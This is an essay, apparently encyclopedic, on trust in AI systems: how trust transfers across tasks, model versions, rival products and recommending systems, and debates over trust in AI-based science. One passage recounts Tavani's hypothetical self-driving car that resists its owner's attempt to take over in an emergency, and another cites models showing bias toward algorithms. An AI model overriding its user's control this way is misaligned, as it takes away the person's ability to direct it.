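# Whether trust in AI systems can transfer between systems and be made transparent

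## What it means to trust an AI system, to transfer that trust and to make it transparent

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). In the basic case, a person depends on a system to do something and may be harmed if it fails. Actual use is more complicated. One assistant corrects grammar, plans holidays and answers medical questions. Its maker keeps replacing the underlying model, rival companies sell similar assistants, and some systems recommend or call on others. The problem of transfer is how much a person's good experience with a system should count when the task, the model or the system changes, which people often decide without noticing. A second problem, transparency, concerns what the trust is based on and who can examine that basis.

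### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Most philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform as needed, whatever one's attitude to it. Trust is reliance plus something further. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of a shelf that gives way, breaking the vase on it. The owner relied on the shelf and is disappointed. If a friend had promised to look after the vase and then left it out on the pavement, the owner could reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology.

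Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that it is reliance on someone's good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on any good will towards them. Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* complains that most later writers have ignored the difference. Hawley argued that trust adds commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch, someone can rely on the leftovers without trusting the colleague to provide them. Once the two have discussed tomorrow's lunch and one has said how much they look forward to it, a missed lunch calls for an apology. Some philosophers deny that a machine could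 ever supply what trust requires beyond reliance, whether that is good will or commitment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the person or thing being trusted. One can exist without the other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Alemi's patients very likely trusted a psychiatrist who was not trustworthy. Conversely, prejudice about someone's gender or race can lead others to doubt a person who deserves belief.

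The Alemi case also illustrates the difference between justified and well-grounded trust. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust is justified when it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when its object really is trustworthy. Patients who had seen nothing wrong arguably had justified trust in an impostor. Similarly, a user may have good evidence for trusting a bad AI system, or poor evidence for trusting a good one.

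Psychologists add trusting behaviour to the list. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet shifted their judgements by similar amounts on advice from either. Recording whether people accept a system's output therefore measures their reliance on it, not what else they feel or believe. Everyday speech blurs this distinction. In another study the paper cites, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". AI researchers tend to use the word as people do in everyday speech, so "transfer of trust" in their work often includes the transfer of reliance alone.

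### Trusting someone to do something

People seldom trust anyone with everything. In Durán and Pozzi's example, a patient trusts a physician to write prescriptions but not to repair a car. Most philosophers therefore treat trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B to do X. In Baier's version, A trusts B with some valued thing C, which also limits what B may do. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple to improve it has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention, because the parents entrusted the babysitter only with their child.

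In the physician example, the patient does not *distrust* the physician with the car. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* summarises Hawley's account of distrust as believing that someone has a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. The physician has made no commitment about cars, so neither attitude fits. Similarly, someone who declines to extend trust to a new task may neither trust nor distrust the other party with it.

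Some philosophers deny that the three-place relation is the basic one. Paul Faulkner gives the example of a baby, who trusts its mother without any thought of what it trusts her to do. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton see no more reason to think that trust is at bottom for some particular purpose than to think this of Antony's love for Cleopatra. Karen Jones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, objects that the three-place analysis leaves out "basal trust", a basic kind that terror often undermines. Defenders answer that general trust can be built up from specific trust. Hawley, for example, defined trusting a person in general as relying on them to fulfil whatever commitments they have. The objections rest on infancy, intimacy and a background sense of safety, but the three-place form fits well when a user is deciding whether to act on an itinerary,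 because the user has a definite task in view.

Writers on AI also describe trust as trust in a particular system to do a particular thing. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a person always trusts a model "to contract C", where the contract spells out what the model should do. The model is trustworthy to that contract if it can do what the contract requires. Everett and colleagues would replace the question "Do people trust AI?" with "Trust which AI to do what?" They cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI or AI for managing staff.

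The third place, the task, makes transfer a real question. If trust had only two places, a person who trusted an assistant would already trust it with everything. With the task included, "the user trusts the assistant to correct grammar" and "the user trusts the assistant to plan a trip" are separate claims, and evidence for the first may support the second strongly, weakly or not at all. The same is true when the task X stays the same and the system B changes.

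### The assistant and the four kinds of transfer

Take a user who has written with an AI assistant for a year. It has corrected the grammar of several hundred emails and reports, and the user, who checked many of the corrections, found them good. This is a track record: observed successes and failures on a known set of cases. The user now considers four steps:

1. asking the assistant for travel or medical advice;
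2. using the assistant's next version;
3. using another company's assistant;
4. accepting a second AI system because the first one recommends it.

The first is transfer across tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) opens with a similar case, in which a student has an AI fix the grammar of an essay and then, without hesitation, trusts it to recommend an itinerary for an unfamiliar city. The system (B) stays the same, but the task (X) changes, and so does the user's ability to notice mistakes. A fluent writer can spot a bad correction by reading it, a traveller may discover that an itinerary is bad only on finding a museum closed, and a patient may never learn that medical advice was bad.

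Users can transfer their trust from one version of an AI system to the next without deciding to. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on testing AI in businesses, providers do not always publish a list of changes when they update the models they host, and they retire versions within twelve to eighteen months of general release. The user sees the same window and product name, but the model's behaviour can change considerably. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of eight transitions between releases of open-source chat models, found that scores on trust benchmarks (standard tests of properties such as safety) shifted by 8 percentage points on average. The sample is small, but it shows that versions with the same name can score differently.

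*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) considers when a changed AI system counts as a different one. In its example, a company takes its assistant into a second country, retrains it on regional data and adds content moderation, and the engineers argue that there are now two systems. The paper ties a system's identity to its level of trustworthiness, so a system whose level drops eventually ceases to exist and another takes its place. The paper acknowledges that this seems to let systems go in and out of existence. Users would also have to know how trustworthy a new version is before they could say whether it was a new version or a different system. For practical purposes, the maker's version number is a better guide to which kind of transfer is taking place, as long as it is used only for that.

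In transfer across systems, the task stays the same, but the product, its maker and usually the underlying model change. Information systems researchers have long studied how people come to trust unfamiliar products. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes their "trust transfer theory", which holds that trust in familiar things such as search engines or smartphones affects people's willingness to rely on a new technology before they have tried it, especially when the tasks are similar. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that trust in an AI's creator can also pass to the AI when people see a meaningful association between the two. A user who switches to a rival company's assistant cannot transfer trust from the old one in this way. The remaining basis for transfer is that both products are AI assistants and do the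 same job, and how strong that basis is depends on what such systems have in common.

The fourth step, transfer through an intermediary, requires the user to trust a new system and also to trust the first system at a new task, since judging other AI systems is different from correcting commas. The system making the recommendation may also be biased. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) asked language models about their trust in algorithms and in human experts. In a January 2026 rerun on newer models, every model chose the algorithm more often than chance, although most models' trust ratings showed no significant gap. A user whose assistant recommends a system would want to know about such a bias. Intermediaries can also be human, as people often accept a system because its developer or an auditor vouches for it.

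Real cases mix the four. For example, someone who asks the new version of a grammar assistant a medical question has changed both the task and the version.

### Whether people transfer trust, and whether they should

Experiments can answer the descriptive question of whether people take each step. There is also the normative question of whether they should, that is, whether the evidence they have is good evidence for the new case.

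The experiment by Biswas and colleagues combines a descriptive finding with a normative premise. They had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and set its accuracy separately for each task. They found that participants who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a rating 3 to 4 points higher. Their premise was that a rational user would reset their beliefs at each new task, because performance can vary so much between tasks. The finding would stand even if that premise were wrong. If accuracy at grammar checking had reliably predicted accuracy at travel planning, the same carry-over might have been sensible.

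People can transfer their trust from one version of a system to the next even when that trust no longer matches the system's performance. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update had made it worse.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* proposes a test for the normative question. It counts trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and checks this by asking whether a person's trust would change if someone tampered with the system's ability to keep the contract. If a user trusts an assistant's travel advice only because its grammar is good, damaging only its knowledge of travel would leave both the grammar and the user's trust unchanged, so the trust would fail the test. If both abilities depended on the same machinery, damaging that machinery might also make the grammar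 worse, and the user's trust would then respond to something relevant. The test does not determine which case applies to any actual assistant.

"Should" also has a wider sense. Everett and colleagues observe that even if an AI could teach and grade as well as human teachers, it would not follow that schools should replace them with it. Evidence about reliability cannot settle that kind of question, and justified trust concerns only the narrower sense of "should".

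### Transparency of a system and transparency of trust

In writing on AI, "transparency" usually means access to how a system produces its outputs. Durán and Pozzi define it as revealing an algorithm's hidden workings and causal connections, so that people understand it better and can form beliefs about its output. For example, a transparent grammar assistant would let the user see what in a sentence led it to move a comma. Opacity is roughly the lack of such access.

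Trust is transparent when people are open about what it is based on. The user's trust in the assistant might be based on a year of corrections, the half of them that the user checked, the maker's reputation, or the confident tone of the replies. The user could list these reasons, and a friend could object to the last one, without either of them knowing anything about the model.

Baier suggested in 1986 that proper trust "survives consciousness, by both parties". In *Trust*, Baier (1991) gave an example of trust that would not survive, in which someone does what others trust them to do only because they fear the consequences of getting caught. That attitude, "if known", would be reason enough to stop trusting them, though the others might go on relying on them. Similarly, suppose the first assistant recommends the second because their makers have a sales agreement. A user who found out might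 well stop trusting the recommendation, even if the second system were excellent. Exposure may also harm sound trust. Baier called trust a "fragile plant" that may not endure the inspection of its roots, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry with a person who trusts a driver to go straight home and then secretly follows them the whole way.

A medical case shows that the reason to rely on a system can be transparent while its workings are not. *Trust and AI* (Kaminski, 2023) describes a contest between several models, built on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients, to sort patients into high and low risk. A neural network, a type of model whose many interacting parameters are hard to interpret, was significantly more accurate than the rest. A colleague of the researcher Rich Caruana had built another model from readable if-then rules, one of which classed patients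 with a history of asthma as low-risk and suitable for treatment at home. Doctors could explain that patients with asthma had died less often in the data because hospitals watched them so closely, which is a reason to keep them in hospital. Caruana concluded that the network would have picked up the same pattern, and worried that it contained other, equally dangerous patterns that nobody could see. People could see the reason to rely on the network, which was its higher accuracy on a known set of patients, but they could not see its workings or the flaw in them.

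Kaminski therefore distinguishes not knowing how a system generated its output from not knowing how well the system works. A track record is evidence of how well it works, but few people compile their own. The grammar user did, by checking corrections for a year. Someone choosing a diagnostic system instead reads an accuracy figure that experts have measured and published, and has to trust those experts to use the figure.

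## Accounts of trust in technology and automated agents

Someone who chooses a diagnostic system by its published accuracy depends on the system, the people who tested it and the company that sells it. Philosophers disagree about which of these a person can trust and which they can only rely on. Durán and Pozzi sort the positions by what each one adds to reliance. The disagreement matters for transfer because people can only carry over to a new task or system what they already had. A user who only ever relied on the grammar assistant, for example, has no trust to carry over to the next version.

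### Reliance without trust

The good will in Baier's account of trust and the commitment in Hawley's are both attributes of people. Karen Jones adds that the person trusted should be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. A friend who keeps a secret only to stay out of trouble does not meet this condition, even though the secret is safe. Other philosophers base trust on responsibility instead of good will. On their view, the person trusted ought to do what they are trusted to do and deserves blame for failing.

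*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applied these accounts to AI. Ryan lists five components of trust: confidence, competence, vulnerability, the possibility of betrayal, and the right motive. The first three can be present when someone uses an AI system, but Ryan argues that the last two cannot, because the system feels nothing about being relied on and cannot be held responsible for what it does. Ryan concludes that people can rely on AI, but that trust in it is misplaced.

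Ryan's most useful case comes from Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, but the robot will not drive through a red light and resists when Tavani tries to take over. Tavani would feel let down, but thinks it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming prevented it from acting otherwise. For Ryan, this feeling is the disappointment people have when something they relied on fails.

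Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, objects that people now build AI systems so deeply into their plans, from navigation to medical diagnosis, that "mere reliance" no longer seems a plausible description. Chen admits that dependence cannot be the whole difference between trust and reliance, because people are also vulnerable to tornadoes and do not resent them. Chen therefore adds that AI systems have derived intentionality, meaning that their states are about things in the world because people designed them for a purpose. This is compatible with Ryan's argument, since a system can have states about a user's travel plans without caring whether the user arrives. Ryan already grants that programmers might give a system motivational states, and denies only that the system would feel anything.

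Ryan limited the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. An assistant that can both correct punctuation and plan holidays hardly fits that description. But the argument depends on AI lacking feelings and responsibility, and handling a wider range of tasks does not give a system either one.

Ryan does not discuss transfer, but on this view only reliance could move from one task or system to another, and only on the basis of past performance. The user would have to ask whether a year of good corrections predicts good itineraries. Ryan cites Onora O'Neill's observation that competent people with the same evidence should agree about reliability but need not agree about whom to trust. It seems to follow that two users with the same record of corrections should reach the same verdict on the assistant's travel advice, and that neither could defend a more generous verdict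 by appealing to loyalty, as people sometimes do with a friend who has let them down.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen rejects the assumption that people can trust only other people and groups. In Nguyen's definition, to trust X to do P is "to have an attitude of not questioning that X will P". Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept straight away that X will do P, and to brush aside questions about whether to accept it. Both dispositions come in degrees, and strong enough evidence can overcome them.

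Nguyen's main example is a climbing rope. A novice halfway up a wall already relies on the rope to survive a fall, but keeps worrying about it. Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, has novices jump off again and again, from slightly higher each time, until falling bores them. They then stop thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb. Nguyen describes losing this kind of trust in other drivers after one swerved across a country road and hit Nguyen's car head-on. Nguyen still relied on other drivers and thought no worse of their intentions, but could not stop being suspicious of them. If this description is right, trust differs from both reliance and a belief in someone's good will.

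Many philosophers find it odd to say that a rope could betray anyone. Nguyen replies that people are annoyed when a bookshelf collapses but react much more sharply when a car's steering fails, because they have made the steering part of how they act. Even if "betrayal" is only a metaphor here, there must be a reason people use it for the steering and not the bookshelf.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) raise a more practical objection in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*. They agree that Nguyen's account avoids treating machines as people, but argue that nobody should take this unquestioning attitude towards AI. Systems that sort people into categories can reinforce social biases, so it would be dangerous to ignore what they do. They consider the reply that society as a whole does the trusting, not each individual. They answer that if a society could rightly stop questioning a technology,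 then so could at least one person who deploys or regulates it, and no such person has the right to ignore it. They concede that most people could reasonably ignore the *system of regulation*, but that would be trust in the institutions that manage AI rather than in AI itself.

This argument is convincing about regulators but less so about users. A climber can safely stop thinking about a rope partly because somebody else tests ropes. Nguyen also allows that a person can question something at one level and trust it at another. A memory researcher can study how human memory fails and still act on her own memory of a doctor's appointment. Similarly, a regulator could measure a grammar assistant's errors at work and accept its suggested commas at home. Bias is harder to deal with because it may show up only across thousands of decisions, and a user who accepts each one has no opportunity to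 notice it. The same user would also struggle to catch what Rathkopf and Heinrichs call strange errors, which are unlike human mistakes.

On Nguyen's account, the grammar user might carry over a habit of not checking. Nguyen agrees that trust almost always covers particular functions, so strictly, trust in the corrections does not include trust in the itineraries. Nguyen does not say whether the habit spreads to other functions, but it could easily persist when hotel suggestions appear in the same window as the grammar corrections.

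Nguyen does address new versions, pointing out that the basic workings of Google Search might change without its users knowing. Because they let it guide their attention, part of their own thinking would change as well. The second layer of the attitude probably makes this worse, since a few odd corrections from a new version might alarm a new user but not one who stopped checking months ago. Nguyen describes people who too readily build new technology into their lives as technologically gullible.

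### Trust as calculated delegation

Mariarosaria Taddeo developed an account of "e-trust" for artificial agents, which have no feelings. Before delegating a task to another program, a program calculates how often the other has succeeded at similar tasks and compares the result with a threshold. If the success rate is high enough, it delegates the task without supervision, which saves it the effort of doing or monitoring the work.

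Chen describes a similar account for people who use AI, and traces it to Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes. The user assigns a probability *m* to the system doing the job, and trusts the system if *m* ≥ *n*, where *n* is the user's threshold. For example, a user who thinks that 98% of an assistant's grammar corrections are right, and would settle for 95%, trusts it with grammar. This account is attractive because it doesn't require the machine to have an inner life, and it makes clear what would change the user's mind.

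The usual objection to this account is that it describes only reliance. Durán and Pozzi report that Nickel, Franssen and Kroes themselves argued that such an account cannot explain why people feel betrayed, or blame someone, when genuine trust goes wrong. This objection has little force against e-trust between programs, because programs do not feel betrayed.

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues try to distinguish trust from reliance by whether a human user still monitors the system. A doctor starts by checking a medical AI's recommendations and forming a view of its accuracy. Once the doctor relies on the AI without checking, Ferrario and colleagues call this simple trust. Durán and Pozzi question why this counts as more than reliance, since people rely on many things they never monitor. Whether or not it is trust, a doctor who stops checking the AI also stops collecting evidence about its accuracy.

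On this account, an estimate of performance could transfer. Chen does not apply the account to a change of task, but both the estimate and the minimum the user would accept can change with the task. Suppose the user guesses that 85% of the assistant's travel suggestions will be good, and would accept 80% because a bad restaurant does little harm. The user should then delegate. If the estimate for medical advice were also 85%, it would fall far short of any sensible threshold.

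Chen quotes an engineering definition of reliability as the probability that an item performs a required function under given conditions for a stated time. Travel planning is a different function from the one the original 98% measured, and the next version is arguably a different item. The old figure may be a useful starting guess for either, but it does not measure their reliability. If the first assistant chooses a second system by a calculation of this kind, the user depends on a threshold that somebody else picked.

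### Trust in makers and users

When a company's assistant fails, people often blame the company. Margit Sutrop concludes that talk of trust in AI is really about the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Durán and Pozzi call this the reductive account and distinguish it from Nickel's 2022 view, in which physicians give an AI system limited authority over some question, such as how likely a patient is to need intensive care after surgery. The physicians expect the system to work as it ought to, given its purpose, but its developers are the ones obliged to make it do so. The physicians trust the developers "through the AI application". Nickel's earlier paper with Franssen and Kroes claimed more cautiously that any usable notion of trustworthy technology "would have to depart significantly" from the one applied to people.

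The maker-based view accounts well for responsibility, and Ryan accepts that part of it. In Ryan's example, eBay customers rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company to protect them from scams. Ryan also argues that if a highly automated car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making software, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility because the car decided for itself.

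Nguyen objects that trust in a thing and trust in its maker are often separate. A climber with an old rope needs to know whether it will still hold after years of use and abuse, not whether the manufacturer meant well. Developers also often do not understand the machine learning systems they have built, and Durán and Pozzi doubt that developers can always foresee how a system that keeps learning will fail.

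Ryan responds to such worries by arguing that companies remain responsible for products they cannot fully control, and that it is good if this makes them more cautious. I think this succeeds as an answer about blame.

It is less useful to a user deciding whether to follow medical advice. That user needs to predict whether the advice is reliable, and a well-meaning company can still build a bad system.

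Although neither Sutrop's account nor Nickel's is about transfer, both suggest that trust in the maker would carry over to the company's next version but not to a rival's product. Nickel's account also suggests a limit, because what developers owe depends on what the system is for. A company takes on an obligation about medical advice if it advertises an assistant for health questions, but not if it only sells a grammar checker. Users therefore have reason to consider what the company has undertaken to provide, as well as how well its product corrects punctuation. If the assistant recommends another company's system, the assistant's maker might be answerable for the recommendation but not for how that system performs.

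### Defences of trustworthy AI

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, called the underlying idea "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the argument behind this complaint:

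1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motivations or good will, or adheres to moral obligations.
2. AI systems have none of these.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

They reject the first premise but accept the second for current systems. They see trust in people and trust in AI as two notions with a common core. Both require reliability and something more, and both matter when a person is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. The additional requirement usually concerns motives or obligations when trusting people, and features such as fairness, transparency and respect for the user's autonomy when trusting AI.

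Zanotti and colleagues' main example is software that detects skin cancer. In testing, such systems have matched human specialists and often beaten them, yet some have done significantly worse on dark skin. A critic could reply that these systems are less reliable for patients with dark skin, so the example does not show that anything beyond reliability matters. Zanotti and colleagues support that point better by asking who is responsible when a diagnosis is wrong and nobody can reconstruct how the system reached it, and how far a treatment plan should depend on the system's output.

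Those questions concern the hospital as much as the software. Rathkopf and Heinrichs complain that the European guidelines conflate the two, and compare this to assuming that trust in a prison system is the same as trust in a prisoner. Zanotti and colleagues defend the term as useful because, they argue, regulators need a notion that covers ethical features as well as accuracy. That is a reason to assess both, but regulators could do so using a different term.

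Zanotti and colleagues' one conclusion about transfer is that accuracy in testing may not carry over to patients under-represented in the data. Their account also seems to imply that fairness and transparency have to carry over along with accuracy. Suppose a new version of the grammar assistant catches more errors overall but starts to "correct" the normal usage of a regional dialect. It is more accurate, but a user who trusted the old version partly because it was fair to dialect speakers has lost one reason for that trust.

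Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp defend trustworthy AI in another way, by tying a system's trustworthiness to obligations that come from its function. In related work on trust in general, Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that people are entitled by default, without positive evidence, to trust someone to do something if a norm requires it and there is no reason for doubt. If this entitlement extended to AI systems and the norms that come with their functions, the grammar user could trust a rival's grammar assistant from the first day, because correcting grammar is what it is for, and nothing would have to transfer from the old assistant. That seems too generous, since badly made products have functions too, but a defender could answer that known faults in products of that kind are already a reason for doubt.

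### A better rival and a worse successor

The accounts differ most clearly when the assistant's maker releases a worse version just as a rival releases a better one. Estimates of performance favor switching to the rival, while trust in the maker favors staying, at least if the company has been honest about faults in the past and the rival is unknown. A user with the unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes may never compare the two, because the old product still has the same name and its corrections still look plausible.

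The user can apply different accounts of trust for different purposes. They could consistently use the rival's assistant for grammar while trusting the original company more to admit its mistakes. But to decide whose corrections to accept, the user needs evidence about how each assistant performs now. The original company's honesty helps with that decision only if it leads the company to publish this evidence, and a habit of not checking makes the user less likely to look for it.

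## Trust in science: experts, instruments and opaque models

Few scientists could check everything that goes into their own papers. They rely on colleagues' measurements, other teams' published results and instruments they could not have built. Philosophers of science often use trust between people to explain how this can still produce knowledge. Scientists now also use results from deep learning models, which are many-layered neural networks that learn from examples. Philosophers disagree about whether this explanation also covers these models.

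### Why scientists have to trust each other

In 1983 a team of 99 physicists published a paper on short-lived "charmed" particles. As Hardwig reported in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The physicists then split into five groups, looked at more than two million pictures and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Hardwig notes that many of the physicists named on such a paper will not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that their result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

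Hardwig analyses such cases with two people, A and B. A has evidence for some claim. B does not, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig argues that B's belief in the claim is then rational, even if B could never follow A's evidence. But B's reasons only show that A is knowledgeable. They add nothing to the case for the claim itself, which was just as strong before B had heard of A. A chain of people deferring to one another must therefore end with someone who has the evidence.

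According to Hardwig, either individual physicists know the final result "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the whole community knows it although no single member does. Either way, the result depends on people doing their parts honestly. Hardwig accepts that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who seems biased or dishonest. Such suspicions matter less between peers, who can test each other's arguments and will detect a colleague's bias.

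Scientists often lack the expertise to check the work of colleagues with different training. Susann Wagenknecht calls a scientist's dependence on such colleagues opaque. Torsten Wilholt adds that research involves value judgements, since scientists must trade some risks off against others. Suppose one member of a team sorts brain scans into healthy and diseased. A stricter standard for disease will miss more patients but alarm fewer healthy people. Colleagues who see only the totals have to trust that whoever set the standard chose an acceptable one.

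Wagenknecht writes that scientists do not trust "indiscriminately, blindly, deeply, and completely". They train newcomers, review each other's papers and keep records so that others can check their work. These practices reduce the need for trust but don't remove it, because someone still has to trust the reviewers and record keepers.

### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, calls this picture the necessary trust view. Koskinen finds it convincing, but argues that it does not fit research that uses opaque AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

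1. Collective science needs trust between people who can take responsibility for their work.
2. A scientist may use an instrument without understanding it, as long as someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it.
3. AI systems cannot take responsibility for anything, so scientists can rely on them but cannot trust them.
4. Many AI systems are opaque even to their developers, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how they work.
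5. Scientists who rely on such systems therefore do so blindly, and the necessary trust view does not account for what they are doing.

The first premise is about trust in the demanding sense, which a colleague can betray by faking data or stealing an idea. The second premise explains why philosophers who hold the necessary trust view have seldom worried about instruments. Koskinen compares instruments to bridges. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers and builders, and a biologist who uses a complicated microscope can likewise trust its designers. This is the maker-based view of trust in technology, with the added condition that the makers understand what they made.

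The fourth premise uses a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know everything about the process that matters to justifying its result. A person can remove ordinary opacity by learning, as the biologist could by studying optics. Koskinen holds that no amount of study would remove the opacity of many AI systems, because their computations are too fast and complex for any human to follow.

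Later work supports the premise that these systems are hard to explain. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers often cannot tell whether a network's behaviour comes from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data. The paper also says that many core parts of deep learning rest on sound mathematics. But general theorems about learning do not show what one trained network has learned about brain scans.

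Koskinen considers several solutions. One is computational reliabilism, which justifies reliance on an opaque system by thoroughly testing its results, but Koskinen objects that this leaves out trust and responsibility. Another is to treat the scientist and the AI system as a single "extended agent" for which the scientist is responsible. The philosopher Andy Clark observes that people do not normally monitor their own memories, and sees no reason to require more monitoring of a tool that has become part of someone's thinking.

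Koskinen replies that scientists do demand more, even of memory. Historians, for example, do not accept recollections as evidence without question. A scientist may get an idea from a hunch that nobody can explain, but has to justify it with evidence that others can examine. A claim produced by an opaque classifier may have no separate justification of this sort. The scientist will probably notice if the classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler mistake.

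The argument covers only claims that scientists accept because an AI system produced them. If scientists use a model to find a promising molecule and then test it in a laboratory, the test justifies their claims about the molecule. Koskinen agrees here with the philosopher Eamon Duede, who argued in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that opacity causes trouble chiefly when scientists treat a network's outputs as claims that need justifying.

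### Peters's reply

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, first points out that many AI methods, such as decision trees and linear regression, are transparent and sometimes predict as well as opaque ones. This limits Koskinen's conclusion to opaque systems but does not refute the argument about them.

In the main reply, Peters disputes the fourth premise, mostly granting that deep networks are opaque but denying that this stops anyone from taking full responsibility for them. Someone might take responsibility for a system by fully understanding its internal workings, or by designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Opacity rules out only the first way, and Peters argues that requiring it is too demanding.

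Peters gives two examples of responsibility without full understanding. Parents are usually liable for damage done by their three-year-old, although they do not fully understand why the child acts as it does and its brain is more complex than any existing AI. Researchers are unaware of many of the processes and background assumptions behind their conclusions, so if responsibility required full understanding, no researcher could take responsibility for their own work.

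The researcher example is a good objection to the premise as Koskinen first stated it, but the child example is weaker. If a child breaks a window, the parent may be liable for it, but that liability gives the neighbours no reason to believe what the child tells them. Koskinen drew a similar distinction in a 2024 response, which Peters quotes. On this view, AI developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for a tool without being able to take the "informed epistemic responsibility" for it that scientific trust requires.

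The response also requires less than full understanding. Someone must be able, when asked, to describe the basis of a set of classifications and explain the criteria for individual ones. People can often do this without knowing how their own brains work, so the opaque researcher is no longer an obvious counterexample.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, answers that people's explanations may be reconstructions too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan can point to amyloid plaques in a particular region of the brain, her training on thousands of scans, and the high accuracy of her earlier classifications. Peters argues that software can provide similar reasons for a model's output, for instance by highlighting the features that influenced it most. Developers can then mask those features to see whether the model's performance drops, or check whether several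 explanation methods agree. Peters concedes that no single method is foolproof, and suggests that trust comes in degrees, so AI-based research might deserve somewhat less of it than research by humans alone.

The comparison works in some cases. A second neuroradiologist can look at the plaques and decide whether they support the diagnosis, and could do the same if software had highlighted them. But if the software highlights an area where doctors see nothing unusual, they learn what influenced the model, but not whether it is a sign of disease. Peters has shown that the fourth premise is too strong, and that explanations can sometimes meet Koskinen's more modest demand. Explanations are least likely to meet it when a model has found a pattern that experts do not know about, and such patterns are one of the main reasons to use a model.

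Peters sees the main problem as the lack of agreement among developers, companies and scientists on rules for documenting and auditing the systems that science uses. Peters argues that developers should explain their design decisions, show why a system suits its task, and involve scientists in building it, and that independent bodies should check the results. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) makes similar proposals, including different levels of verification and clear standards for attributing work. It also warns that AI could produce what looks like rigorous science "faster than anyone can actually verify". In that case, such rules will work only if enough people have time to apply them.

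Some researchers already limit their reliance on AI tools. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), researchers thought aloud as they used these tools in the early stages of research. They deliberately kept to lower-stakes tasks and gained confidence gradually by checking the logic of the outputs, so "blind" is too strong a word for their trust. But they could not trace where the outputs came from, and made up for it partly by checking by hand and partly by judging how socially credible a source seemed.

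### Deep learning models and instruments

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, assumes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning and asks what justifies them. Duede thinks a model's past accuracy is not enough on its own, so the obvious candidates are the justifications scientists already have for relying on instruments and on experts.

Some instruments work through a physical process. Heat makes mercury expand, so the temperature of a liquid causes the reading on a thermometer. In a Geiger counter, radiation frees an electron in a gas with an electric field across it, that electron frees others, and the cascade produces a detectable charge. Once scientists have established the conditions in which such an instrument works consistently, they can rely on the physical process without understanding it. Scientists long used mercury thermometers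 based on observed correlations, and Galileo kept improving his telescopes without an adequate theory of lenses.

Other instruments work by applying a theory. A computer simulation of a double pendulum starts from equations of motion and approximates their solution step by step. Nobody can check every step in practice, but scientists can state the equations, explain the method of approximation and say when both apply. In principle they could do the whole calculation by hand.

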